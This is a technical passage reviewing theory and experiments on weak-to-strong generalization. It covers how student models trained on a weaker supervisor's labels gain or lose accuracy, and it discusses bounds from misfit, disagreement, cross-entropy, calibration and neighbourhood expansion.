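The gap between the loss from single supervisors and the loss from ensembles narrowed as the students got larger. Xu and colleagues interpret this as larger students approaching the posterior mean, but it could also mean that both groups were running out of room to improve.

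### Cross-entropy against reverse cross-entropy

In the cross-entropy version of the theorem, the misfit KL(s‖w) equals the reverse cross-entropy between the two models minus the entropy of the student's output. Xu and colleagues infer that confident students gain more, but this follows only if the other terms stay the same as confidence rises. The earlier student that always forecasts 0.999999 was very confident, yet had a higher cross-entropy than its supervisor.

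Their second claim is that reverse cross-entropy works better when the supervisor is unsure. They tested it by multiplying every label's distance from ½ by a factor α, so that at α = 0.001 a label of 1 becomes 0.5005. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate even at that value, while those trained with ordinary cross-entropy rapidly lost accuracy as α fell.

For a single input with two classes, reverse cross-entropy is linear in the student's probability, so its minimum is at 0 or 1, depending only on which class the supervisor gives the higher probability. Shrinking the label towards 0.5 doesn't change which class that is. Xu and colleagues state this as a general result, but their proof treats the original labels as nearly certain. Without that assumption, shrinking the labels can change the minimum. For example, suppose a student must give the same probability to four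 inputs, and the supervisor's labels are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.01. Reverse cross-entropy pushes the student towards 0. Shrinking the labels with α at 0.1 turns them into 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.451, and the loss then pushes the student towards 1.

The experiment also makes the labels less confident without making them wrong more often. But a supervisor that is uncertain because it can't determine the answer will often assign more probability to the wrong class, and reverse cross-entropy then pushes the student strongly towards that class.

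When the labels were unchanged, neither loss was better in every case. Each of the first two rows below covers six pairs of GPT-2 or Qwen models.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Preferences about helpfulness | reverse cross-entropy more accurate in all 6 pairs |
| Preferences about harmlessness | ordinary cross-entropy more accurate in 5 of 6 |
| Amazon Polarity | reverse more accurate in 2 of 3, with 1 tie |
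| ImageNet, ResNet-50 student | ordinary 61.7%, reverse 44.7% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/8 student | ordinary 66.7%, reverse 54.6% |

ImageNet is the only task here with many classes, and reverse cross-entropy did far worse on it. Xu and colleagues recommend mixing the two losses, either in a weighted sum or by using reverse cross-entropy for the supervisor's least confident labels and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. One of these mixtures had or tied for the highest accuracy in all 17 comparisons. But they report the best of four or five settings for each mixture and describe no separate validation data for choosing among them, so some of the advantage may come from selection.

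### Noise in features that the student lacks

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the gain to the supervisor's variance, and identifies which part of that variance the student removes. The supervisor and student are linear models on frozen features, and both models can express the target almost exactly. The supervisor's errors come mainly from noise of variance σ² in the n labels it was trained on. The supervisor then labels m inputs for the student.

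The formula counts directions in the space of features. The supervisor's features span d_w directions and the student's span d_s. The overlap, d_sw, is 0 if the two sets are unrelated, and it equals the smaller of the two numbers if one set contains the other. For Gaussian features, the parts of the errors that come from label noise are

- supervisor's variance = σ²·d_w / (n − d_w − 1)
- student's variance = σ²·[d_sw + (d_s/m)·(d_w − d_sw)] / (n − d_w − 1)

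The student copies the supervisor's noise in full along the shared directions. Noise along the other directions is unrelated to the student's features, so it acts like random errors in the labels. A model with d_s adjustable weights that is fitted to m such labels retains only a fraction d_s/m of this noise, which approaches zero as m grows.

The paper's example is a model that identifies the brand of a car. The supervisor relies on the car's design, which takes many features to represent, while the student relies on the logo, which takes few. If the supervisor has learned something false about the shape of headlights, that mistake is mostly unrelated to logos, and the student averages it out over many cars.

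Suppose d_w is 200, d_s is 100 and m is 1,000. The student's variance is then 14.5% of its supervisor's with an overlap of 10, and 50.5% with an overlap of 90. More labels could reduce these figures to 5% and 45% at best.

This agrees with the projection theorem. Dong and colleagues average errors over the student's training inputs, where its fit is an exact projection. If both models can express the target, their variances therefore differ by the misfit. A large misfit is a good sign here because, under these assumptions, the student can drop only noise.

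Those assumptions restrict the overlap, though. Dong and colleagues include the case where the overlap is zero, but in their Gaussian setting that would make the two sets of features independent. Two independent sets can both predict the target almost exactly only if the target is almost zero. For example, a logo and a design that both identify the brand must be related through the brand. One shared direction is enough for one task, so the overlap can still be small relative to d_w.

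The synthetic test has a similar problem to the ridge-regression example. The target uses 300 of the 20,000 input coordinates, and the label noise has a variance of 0.01. The published settings give the target an average square of only about 0.0003. With 1,000 true labels and an overlap of 10, the formulas give the supervisor an error of about 0.0028, nine times that of a model that always predicts zero. The measured errors followed the theoretical curves, which confirms the calculation, but in this test there was little error to remove besides noise. When Dong and colleagues lowered the noise variance to 0.0004, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

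They also tested age estimation from real photographs. Five ResNet image models supervised CLIP ViT-B/32, a model pretrained on images and captions. The student tended to recover more of the performance gap when a smaller share of the supervisor's directions overlapped with its own. Adding artificial noise to the true labels further increased the fraction of the gap recovered, as one would expect if students mostly filter noise.

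*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) ran a larger test of similarity on language models, pairing four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 tasks. It measured how similar the models in each pair were before the student saw any of the supervisor's labels. It found a strong negative correlation between similarity and weak-to-strong performance, which Dong and colleagues cite as agreeing with their theory. However, a student may start out very different from its supervisor and then learn to imitate it, so similarity before training doesn't measure misfit.

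Bias made up most of the error in Xu and colleagues' language models, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not quantify gains in bias. They expect the student's features to play a different role when bias dominates. The student may then need more directions to express the target, whereas fewer directions are better when noise dominates because the student retains less of it.

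### Do larger students disagree more or less?

In the ridge-regression example, misfit falls to its minimum as the student gets larger. In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's GPT-2 tests, larger students had higher misfit and lower loss. Both results can be true because a "larger" student means something different in each case.

If a student gains features without losing any, it can fit the supervisor at least as well as before, so an exact fit can't have a larger misfit. The random features in the ridge-regression example only add new ways to combine the same inputs. GPT-2-XL's features come from separate pretraining and don't include GPT-2-medium's, and a linear head on them may be less able to copy some of the supervisor's errors.

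The valuer from the earlier example shows both effects. It correctly adds or subtracts 20 for a sea view and wrongly adds or subtracts 30 for the paint on the door, so its error is 900. All the students below use floor area and number of bedrooms, and some also use other features.

| Student's additional features | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,300 | 400 | 500 |
| paint | 400 | 1,300 | −400 |
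| view | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| view and paint | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Adding a feature to any of these students lowers the misfit. Adding the view to the first student raises its gain from 500 to 900, but then adding paint reduces the gain to zero. Replacing paint with the view raises both misfit and gain, as in the GPT-2 tests. On this account, pretraining had given the larger GPT-2 models features that fit the task better and the supervisor's mistakes worse.

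Some of the misfit in those tests may have another explanation. Mulgund and Pabbaraju penalised large weights and used a training objective that is hard to minimise, so the larger students may also have been further from their best fit. That extra distance can't easily explain why these students' loss fell.

Burns and colleagues had found a similar pattern with fully fine-tuned models. Even without early stopping, larger students agreed with their supervisor less often than smaller ones did, especially on examples where the supervisor was wrong, so most of the added disagreement on those examples was probably correction. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones when fine-tuning data are limited.

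That trouble may disappear with enough training. In an experiment in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), GPT-2-XL's accuracy fell below its supervisor's 90.95% after additional epochs of training on GPT-2's labels. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which used up to 512 billion tokens of supervisor-labelled text, larger students outperformed their supervisor only when the text was limited. With enough text, they matched the supervisor, as the student in the last row of the table does.

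A larger student didn't always do better in Xu and colleagues' experiments either. With ordinary cross-entropy and Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, Qwen-14B was less accurate than Qwen-7B on both preference datasets. Its accuracy was 96.0% on harmlessness and 66.0% on helpfulness, compared with 96.5% and 68.5% for Qwen-7B. Qwen-14B also had a higher loss on Amazon Polarity. Xu and colleagues suggest that the largest student reduced its misfit too far, and they expect an intermediate size to be best. They don't report these students' misfit, so the explanation is untested.

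In random-feature models, the effect of size also depends on other conditions. Zeinalpour and Najafi find that whichever is scarcer, student width or supervisor-labelled data, controls how much error the student filters out. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) examines when the student's error falls faster than the supervisor's as the amount of data grows. If variance dominates the supervisor's error, some student can always achieve this by reducing that variance. In another regime, the student must be wider than its supervisor to do so. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, define strength by width alone, but whether the student improves at all can depend on when it stops training. For one class of targets, the student's error at a suitable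 stopping time shrinks as the square of the supervisor's.

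## How far disagreement limits the gain

Proving an upper limit on the gain requires almost no assumptions about the student, whereas proving a lower limit requires strong ones. A student that always agrees with its supervisor cannot be more accurate, and one that disagrees only slightly can be only slightly more accurate. The largest possible gain for a given amount of disagreement depends on whether one measures accuracy, squared error or cross-entropy.

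### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a task has two classes and each input has one correct answer. Where the student and the supervisor agree, they are both right or both wrong, so these inputs cannot make one model more accurate than the other. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let D be the disagreement rate and q the share of disagreements in which the student is right. The student then gains qD in accuracy and loses (1 − q)D, which gives

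**accuracy gain = D(2q − 1)**

This holds for any two classifiers, however they were trained. It is a special case of the earlier formula gain = misfit × (2a − 1). If the classes are written as 0 and 1, the squared misfit equals D and a equals q. In regression, a can exceed 1 because a student can move towards the truth and stop short of it. With two classes, a changed answer is either right or wrong, so q never exceeds 1 and the gain never exceeds D.

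A student that disagrees with its supervisor on 3% of inputs is therefore at most 3 percentage points more accurate, and we can establish this without any true labels. Disagreement also limits the performance gap recovered. If the supervisor is right on 70% of inputs and the student's ceiling is 90%, the student must disagree with the supervisor on at least 10% of inputs to recover half the gap.

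The gain is positive only if q is above one half. Estimating q requires labels, but only for disagreements. If q is 0.6, a random sample of 100 labelled disagreements gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.05, so q is about two standard errors above one half.

The supervisor's error rate sets a further limit. Every disagreement that the student wins is a supervisor error, so qD cannot exceed that rate, and

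q ≤ (supervisor's error rate)/D

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 30% of inputs and D is 20%. The student's error rate could be as low as 10%, if every disagreement corrects a supervisor error, or as high as 50%, if every disagreement is a new mistake. In the first case, all the student's remaining errors would be copied from the supervisor.

If D is 40%, it exceeds the supervisor's 30% error rate, so at least 10 of the 40 percentage points, a quarter of the disagreements, must be student errors. The student's error rate is then between 10% and 70%. The best case is the same as with D at 20%, but now all of the student's errors are its own rather than copied from the supervisor.

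| Disagreement rate | Largest possible q | Student's error, best case | Student's error, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| 40% | 0.75 | 10% | 70% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 30% | 90% |

The student's best possible accuracy rises until D, the rate at which it disagrees with the supervisor, reaches the supervisor's error rate, and falls after that. Once D is more than twice the supervisor's error rate, the student must be less accurate than the supervisor. So someone who knows that a supervisor is wrong on at most 5% of inputs, and finds that the student disagrees with it on 12%, can reject the student without labelling more data.

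### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the two models can disagree and both be wrong. Let r be the share of disagreements in which the supervisor is right. Then

**accuracy gain = D(q − r)**

and q + r can be less than 1. The student no longer has to win half of the disagreements, only more of them than the supervisor does. Among 1,000 disagreements, it might be right in 200, the supervisor in 100 and neither in the other 700. The student is then more accurate, although q is only 0.2.

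The gain still cannot exceed the disagreement rate D, q still cannot exceed the supervisor's error rate divided by D, and a D above twice the supervisor's error rate still means a loss. But D is likely to be a looser limit on tasks with many classes, because disagreements in which both models are wrong raise D without affecting the gain. On a task like ImageNet, a student could replace one wrong dog breed with another on a large share of the images without becoming more accurate than its supervisor.

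### Squared loss

For numerical answers, the limits come from the triangle formed by target, supervisor and student, whose sides are the roots of the two errors and of the misfit. By the triangle inequality, the root of the student's error can be no more than the sum of the other two sides and no less than the difference between them. Squaring these limits and subtracting them from the supervisor's error gives

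−misfit − 2√(misfit × supervisor's error) ≤ gain ≤ 2√(misfit × supervisor's error) − misfit

In the earlier example, where the student must answer with a constant, the supervisor's error was 8 and the misfit was 4. Their square roots are about 2.83 and 2, so the student's error lies between 0.83² and 4.83², or about 0.7 and 23.3. Without further assumptions, the gain could be anywhere from −15.3 to 7.3. The projection theorem raises the lower limit to 4. The next table gives the limits for other misfits when the supervisor's error is 8.

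| Misfit | Lowest gain, nothing assumed | Lowest gain, projection theorem | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | −1.7 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | −15.3 | 4 | 7.3 |
| 8 | −24 | 8 | 8 |
| 32 | −64 | impossible | 0 |

For a given misfit, the gain is highest when the student moves from the supervisor straight towards the target, and lowest when it moves straight away. The projection theorem's assumptions allow the first case but rule out the second. For example, suppose the supervisor answers 2 and 6, the truth is 2 and 2, and the student must answer 2 on the first input and at most 3.17 on the second. The class of such students is convex and contains the target. Training takes the student to (2, 3.17), with a misfit of 4 and a gain of 7.3. The constant student had the same misfit but a gain of only 4, because its class is linear.

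A small misfit limits the gain much less here than for accuracy. In the first row, the misfit is 1% of the supervisor's error, but the gain could be 19% of that error. For example, if an estimate is off by 10, moving it 1 closer to the true value reduces the squared error from 100 to 81, a gain of 19, while the squared disagreement is only 1.

Under squared loss, misfit alone does not limit the gain unless it is zero, in which case the gain is also zero. Otherwise, the upper limit also depends on the supervisor's error. If that error were 800 instead of 8, a misfit of 4 would allow a gain of 109.

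### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy has a similar square-root limit. Yao and colleagues prove it as Theorem 1 of *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with the misfit measured by forward KL, as in ordinary training:

**supervisor's error − C√misfit ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√misfit**

Both errors are KL divergences from the target, so the gain is at most C√misfit and the loss is at most the same amount. The theorem makes no assumption about convexity, realizability or how well the student fits its labels. It does require that neither model ever gives a class a probability below some positive number γ. The constant is

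C = (√2/γ)·log(1/γ)

The constant depends on γ because cross-entropy is very sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose the supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 and the student gives it 0.01. The student's loss is lower by log 10, or 2.3, while the forward misfit on a task with two classes is only 0.007. No fixed multiple of √misfit could bound the gain in all such cases, so the constant has to grow as γ shrinks.

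The published proof contains a faulty step. It takes an inequality that compares the average of one function under two distributions and applies it to two different functions, one for each model. The theorem is still true, and a shorter argument gives a smaller constant. On a single input, the gain is

Σ g·(log s − log w)

summed over classes. Above γ, the logarithm changes at most 1/γ times as fast as its argument, so no term in brackets is larger than the difference between the two probabilities divided by γ. Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to √(KL(w‖s)/2). The target's probabilities sum to 1, so the gain on this input is at most √(KL(w‖s)/2)/γ. Averaging over inputs gives the theorem with C = 1/(γ√2), because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average.

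Even the smaller constant is large. A supervisor that assigns every class a probability of at least γ has an error of at most log(1/γ), and the gain cannot exceed that error. The theorem therefore improves on this bound only when C√misfit is below log(1/γ).

| Smallest probability γ | Largest supervisor error | Published C | Misfit below which it adds something | C from the shorter proof | Misfit below which it adds something |
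|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 33 | 0.005 | 7.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 651 | 0.00005 | 71 | 0.004 |

If the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.5 and the student assigns 0.45, the misfit is roughly 0.005. Classifiers often give unlikely classes probabilities far below 1%, and then neither constant gives a useful bound. The theorem still establishes that, for any fixed γ, the gain must go to zero as the misfit does.

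The square root cannot be removed from the bound. Suppose the true answer is certain and the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.5. A student that gives it 0.6 has a gain of 0.18 and a misfit of 0.020. A student that gives it 0.51 has a hundredth of that misfit but about a ninth of the gain.

### An objective that lowers its own limit

Training minimises the misfit, and a smaller misfit reduces the maximum possible gain. Yao and colleagues call this a paradox and conclude that the training objective probably constrains the improvement. They also advise choosing an accurate supervisor, because the student's error must lie within a band centred on the supervisor's error.

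The severity of the conflict depends on what the student can represent. If the student's model class contains the supervisor, only limited data or early stopping keeps the student from matching it, as with the fully fine-tuned networks discussed earlier. If the class cannot express the supervisor's errors, the misfit stops falling at some positive value, where the projection theorem guarantees a gain.

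Deliberately raising the misfit would lift the upper limit on the gain, but it wouldn't determine which way the student moves. In the constant-answer example, moving the student's answer from 4 to 2 doubles the misfit and raises the gain from 4 to 8, while moving it to 6 also doubles the misfit but lowers the gain to −8. A method that increases disagreement therefore needs another source of information about the truth, such as a reason to trust the student's pretrained features. Burns and colleagues' confidence term, for example, helps only if the student's predictions tend to be right where they contradict the labels.

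### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives 70%, for example, 70% should be correct. Yao and colleagues ask how far a student's calibration can depart from its supervisor's, using a measure called marginal calibration error. For each class, one groups the inputs by the probability that the model gives to the class, and compares this probability with the share of the group that really belongs to the class. The absolute differences are averaged over inputs and summed over classes, so the result lies between 0 and 2. Their Theorem 2 states that the two models' calibration errors differ by at most

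2√(1 − exp(−misfit))

This limit does not contain γ because calibration compares probabilities directly rather than their logarithms. A misfit of 0.01 would allow the calibration errors to differ by up to 0.2.

The theorem is false as stated. A counterexample has two equally common inputs, one certain to be positive and the other certain to be negative. A supervisor that assigns both a 0.5 probability of being positive is perfectly calibrated, since half of the inputs with that forecast are positive. Suppose the student assigns 0.51 to the positive input and 0.49 to the negative one. It classifies both correctly, but it is badly underconfident, because every input to which it assigns 0.51 is positive. Its calibration error is 0.98, while the misfit is only 0.0002. For that misfit, the theorem would allow the student's and supervisor's calibration errors to differ by only 0.03.

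The proof's first step mistakenly replaces the frequency within each group with the true probability for each individual input. These are the same only if all inputs with the same forecast also have the same true probability. The rest of the argument is sound, but it proves the limit for a different quantity, the average distance between a model's probabilities and the true ones. By that measure, the supervisor in the example scores 1 and the student 0.98, well within the limit. But this distance measures accuracy as much as calibration, so the theorem does not guarantee that a student close to a well-calibrated supervisor will be well calibrated.

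### What longer training did

Yao and colleagues tested these ideas on harmlessness preferences, using GPT-2 and Pythia models and 4,000 training examples per model, as in their comparison of forward and reverse KL.

After one epoch of training, a given student was more accurate when its supervisor was larger. This agrees with the band in Theorem 1, but almost any account of learning from labels would predict it. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated, and as supervisor size increased, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose. Yao and colleagues suggest a trade-off between the supervisor's calibration and the amount of disagreement. Even if Theorem 2 were true, it would not have predicted this curve, because it only limits how far apart the two models can be.

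They then trained for more epochs so that the students would imitate their supervisors more closely. Pythia-70M supervised the three larger Pythia models, and the smallest GPT-2 supervised the three larger ones. In both families, the students' accuracy fell. Their calibration error fell too, so closer imitation wasn't worse in every respect. The supervisors were the following:

| Supervisor | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
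|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.45% | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 | 90.95% | 0.042 |

Expected calibration error is half the marginal error with two classes. Both measures moved towards the supervisor's values, as expected if the misfit on test inputs was shrinking.

In the runs mentioned earlier, GPT-2-XL ended up less accurate than its supervisor, which Yao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Imitation alone can't produce this result, because a perfect copy has exactly its supervisor's accuracy. By the counting identity, the student must have disagreed with the supervisor on some test inputs and been wrong in more than half of those cases. A model of this size may have memorised its 4,000 labels, mistakes included, and generalised from them in ways that the supervisor did not. Its misfit would then be close to zero on the training inputs but not on new ones. The published plots can't confirm this,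 because they show accuracy and calibration error for each length of training but not the misfit on test inputs.

The supervisor is wrong on only 9.05% of the test pairs, so no student can improve on it by more than 9.05 points. A student that disagrees with it on more than 18.1% of the pairs is certain to do worse.

### A limit that ignores misfit

In random-feature networks, which have a random, fixed bottom layer and a trained top layer, the supervisor's error limits the student whatever the misfit is. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when the target is scaled so that its average square is 1, the student's error is at least three-quarters of the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's is at least 0.0075, whereas the triangle inequality would allow a perfect student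 with a misfit of 0.1. Their supervisor is the best fit that its features allow, and their student starts from zero, so training can only build up parts of the supervisor's function. This confines the student to a ball with the zero function and the supervisor at opposite ends, and the target lies outside that ball. The same limit applies to an exact fit within any convex class that contains the zero function, but not to a student that starts from a good pretrained head. Oliveira and Paquette obtain the square itself as the limit, without the factor of three-quarters, for formulas that approximate the errors of such networks when inputs have many dimensions. As mentioned earlier, a well-timed stop reaches this order of improvement for targets that are single spherical harmonics, which are pure wave patterns on a sphere. Their proof assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones.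 With a mixture of two patterns, the student can fall short because by the time it learns the weaker pattern, it has also copied the supervisor's errors on the stronger one. In their example, with inputs of dimension d, the supervisor's error shrinks as d⁻³ and the best student's as d⁻⁵, rather than as d⁻⁶, the square of the supervisor's rate.

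## Which supervisor errors produce disagreement

When a student and its supervisor answer the same question differently, at least one of them is wrong, but the size of the disagreement does not show which one. The projection theorem guarantees only that the student's corrections outweigh its new mistakes on average. A developer who wants to act on a disputed label needs to know more about the supervisor's errors, above all whether the student can learn to reproduce them.

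### One disputed label

In the earlier example with supervisor (2, 6), student (4, 4) and target (2, 2), the disagreement was equally large on both inputs, although only the second label was wrong. When disagreements differ in size, checking the largest first still doesn't reliably find the wrong labels. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, and the supervisor answers 2 on the first and 6 on the others. A student limited to constant answers then answers 5, so it disagrees most on the first input. The true answer could be 2 on every input, which makes the first label correct, or 6 on every input, which makes it wrong. Both cases satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

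| | Input 1 | Inputs 2, 3 and 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 2 | 6 | |
| Student | 5 | 5 | |
| Squared disagreement | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Gain if the target is 2 | −9 | 7 | 3 |
| Gain if the target is 6 | 15 | −1 | 3 |

A large disagreement shows that a label is unlike the others the student fitted. The label may still be correct if most of the others share an error. If the target is 2, the most disputed label is the only correct one, and replacing it with the student's answer would make it wrong. If the target is 6, it is the only wrong one, and the same replacement would improve the labels.

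The theorem guarantees the inequality only on average over the whole distribution, because the small step in its proof moves the student towards the target on all inputs at once. For the inequality to hold on a subset, the student would need to be able to move towards the target on that subset alone, which a constant student cannot do. Selecting every input where the student and supervisor disagree would preserve the guarantee, since the other inputs add nothing to misfit or gain. The guarantee is lost if a threshold selects only the large disagreements.

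### Errors that the student copies

Errors that the student copies produce no disagreement. If the supervisor is inside the student class, the student copies all of its errors, so misfit and gain are both zero however wrong the supervisor is. Other supervisors fall between this case and one where the student corrects every error. In the next table, the target is 10 on two equally likely inputs, the student must again give a constant answer, and every supervisor has an error of 25.

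| Supervisor | Student | Misfit | Gain | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 15) | 15 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| (11, 17) | 14 | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| (17, 9) | 13 | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| (15, 5) | 10 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The student copies the shared part of the supervisor's errors and drops the rest, so equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students.

Language models also copy their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues measured how often students and supervisors gave the same answer on test inputs. After ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, and this pattern appeared on all their tasks. The two models can agree on a correct answer only where the supervisor is correct, so the excess must be shared errors. If the supervisor is right on 70% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 85%, the student repeats at least half of the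 supervisor's errors.

To become more accurate than its supervisor, a student has to reject wrong labels at a much higher rate than right ones. Suppose there are two classes and the supervisor is wrong on 30% of inputs. A student that rejects a tenth of the wrong labels and a tenth of the right ones corrects 3 percentage points of error and adds 7. To break even, it has to reject wrong labels at 7/3 the rate of right ones. This ratio rises as the supervisor gets more accurate, and is 9 when the supervisor is wrong on 10% of inputs.

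In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students agreed less with the supervisor, and agreement fell most where the supervisor was wrong. The trend also appeared in cross-entropy, so it did not depend on counting only the most probable answer. Adding the confidence term reduced agreement further, mainly on wrong labels. In a few settings, the student matched the true labels more often than it matched the supervisor's.

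### Learnable errors and random errors

Burns and colleagues also simulated supervisors to study the effect of different errors. They took features for the SciQ science questions from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family and trained linear classifiers, which served as the supervisors, on only the first k features. A student given more features can reproduce any of these classifiers exactly. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with true labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

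| Source of the supervisor's errors | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A classifier that uses a subset of the student's features | No substantial improvement, and agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy |
| Random flips of true labels, with the same accuracy | Much higher accuracy than the labels |
| A classifier with 300 features, plus random flips | Accuracy close to that of the classifier without the flips |

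In the last case, the student removed the random errors but kept the classifier's errors. In the first case, agreement fell just short of 100%, probably because the data were finite and training included a light penalty on large weights.

In a further test on whole datasets of text, Burns and colleagues flipped enough true labels to match a weak model's error rate. In each version of the labels, they flipped those of random examples, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the examples on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident, or the examples it got right most confidently. The share of the performance gap that students recovered varied widely between versions, even though the labels were equally accurate.

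Students' progress during training also varied with the type of supervisor error. Students quickly learned errors that fell on the longest prompts. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training. With labels from a real weak model, they often improved at first and later began to learn its mistakes.

In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to each prompt that gave the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's opinion. Students then recovered 0.2% of the performance gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence term, they recovered 4.6% instead of about 80%. Future models may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, and Burns and colleagues warn that such models might generalise much less well than the ones they tested.

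Charikar and colleagues discuss these simulations in an appendix. They argue that such differences between kinds of misfit don't arise in their regression setting because misfit there moves the student only towards the truth, a claim discussed earlier. This is true on average, and the simulations don't contradict it. In the table of four supervisors, each unit of misfit brings one unit of gain. The pattern of errors still matters because it determines the amount of misfit, which differs between the supervisors. Charikar and colleagues accept that the nature of the disagreement might also matter in other settings, such as classification.

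A student can also share an error with its supervisor without having copied it, for instance because both models learned it in pretraining. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this overlap, since accurate models often agree anyway. If two models are each right on 80% of two-class questions and their errors are unrelated, they would agree on 68% of the questions and both be wrong on 4%. If they instead agree on 90%, they are both wrong on 15%.

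*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a similarity measure called CAPA, which adjusts for chance agreement and uses the models' probabilities. The paper reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests) strengthens this trend. Shared errors lower misfit without making either model more accurate, so low misfit between two recent models could reflect common mistakes as easily as a good supervisor.

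### Correction through neighbouring examples

The simulations suggest that a student corrects a supervisor's error when fitting it would make the student get other examples wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem about classification. Each example has a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases. The student is robust at an example if it gives the same answer to the example and all its neighbours.

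The theorem deals with one true class at a time, for instance all positive film reviews. Let α be the share of these examples that the supervisor labels wrongly, and assume that α is below one half. The correctly labelled examples must then "expand" into the wrongly labelled ones, which the theorem defines with two constants, c and q:

Any function in the student class is right and robust on some share u of the correctly labelled examples. If u is greater than q, the neighbours of those examples make up more than a share c·u of the wrongly labelled examples.

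For example, if c is 0.8 and a student is right and robust on 90% of the correctly labelled examples, at least 72% of the wrongly labelled examples must be neighbours of examples in that 90%.

Let D be the disagreement rate within the true class, and let ρ be the share of examples at which the student is not robust. The theorem requires q to be less than ¾(1 − 2α). It also requires the examples on which the student either disagrees with the supervisor or is not robust to make up at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the total. Then

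**student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α)**

Disagreement raises the error bound here, whereas misfit lowers it in the projection theorem. With no assumption about neighbours, the error can be as high as D + α, as in the earlier counting argument. Expansion reduces the α term and makes it negative once c exceeds 2/3. For a student that is robust everywhere, the bound guarantees an improvement if D is below 3cα/2.

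The proof shows where the corrections fall:

1. The limit on disagreement ensures that the student is right and robust on at least three quarters of the correctly labelled examples.
2. By expansion, the neighbours of those examples include at least a share ¾c of the wrongly labelled ones.
3. Robustness gives each of these neighbours the same answer as an example that the student classifies correctly. Both have the same true class, so the answer is right for the neighbour too.
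4. The supervisor labelled that neighbour wrongly, so the student disagrees with it there and is right.

Let v be the share of wrong labels that the student corrects. Its disagreements with the supervisor include αv corrections and any new mistakes. Its errors are those new mistakes plus the α(1 − v) supervisor errors it did not correct. The student's error is therefore at most D + α(1 − 2v). Since v is at least ¾c, the stated bound holds even without its last term.

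Suppose α is 20%, c is 0.8 and the student is robust everywhere. The student must then disagree with the supervisor on at least 16% of examples, because even if it fits all the correct labels, it must correct 80% of the wrong ones. Lang and colleagues also prove a sharper bound that replaces three quarters with the student's actual share.

| Disagreement rate | Bound on the student's error | Sharper bound |
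|---|---|---|
| 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 20% | 16% | 10% |
| 24% | 20% | 16% |
| 30% | 26% | 25% |

At 16%, every disagreement is a correction the student could not avoid. Disagreement beyond 16% may consist of new mistakes, so it raises the bound. The projection theorem has no such term because it assumes an exact fit, which leaves only unavoidable misfit. Despite the opposite signs, both results favour a student that fits the labels as closely as its class allows.

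The expansion condition may also explain why students copied some of the simulated errors and corrected others. If a labeller flips labels at random, most wrongly labelled texts will have correctly labelled paraphrases. If it mislabels the longest texts, their paraphrases will usually be long too, so they will also be mislabelled. Expansion is then weak, and a student can learn the error while still giving neighbouring texts the same label.

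### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on film reviews from IMDb. Their supervisor was a rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model. The researchers generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. The errors and disagreement rates below are the worst of five training runs.

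| True class | Expansion c | Supervisor's error | Disagreement | Sharper bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly separates negative reviews, where the student improved on the rule, from positive reviews, where it did slightly worse. Judging by disagreement alone would have given the opposite result, because the student disagreed with the rule more than twice as often on positive reviews. From these figures, about four fifths of the disagreements on negative reviews were corrections, compared with just under half on positive ones.

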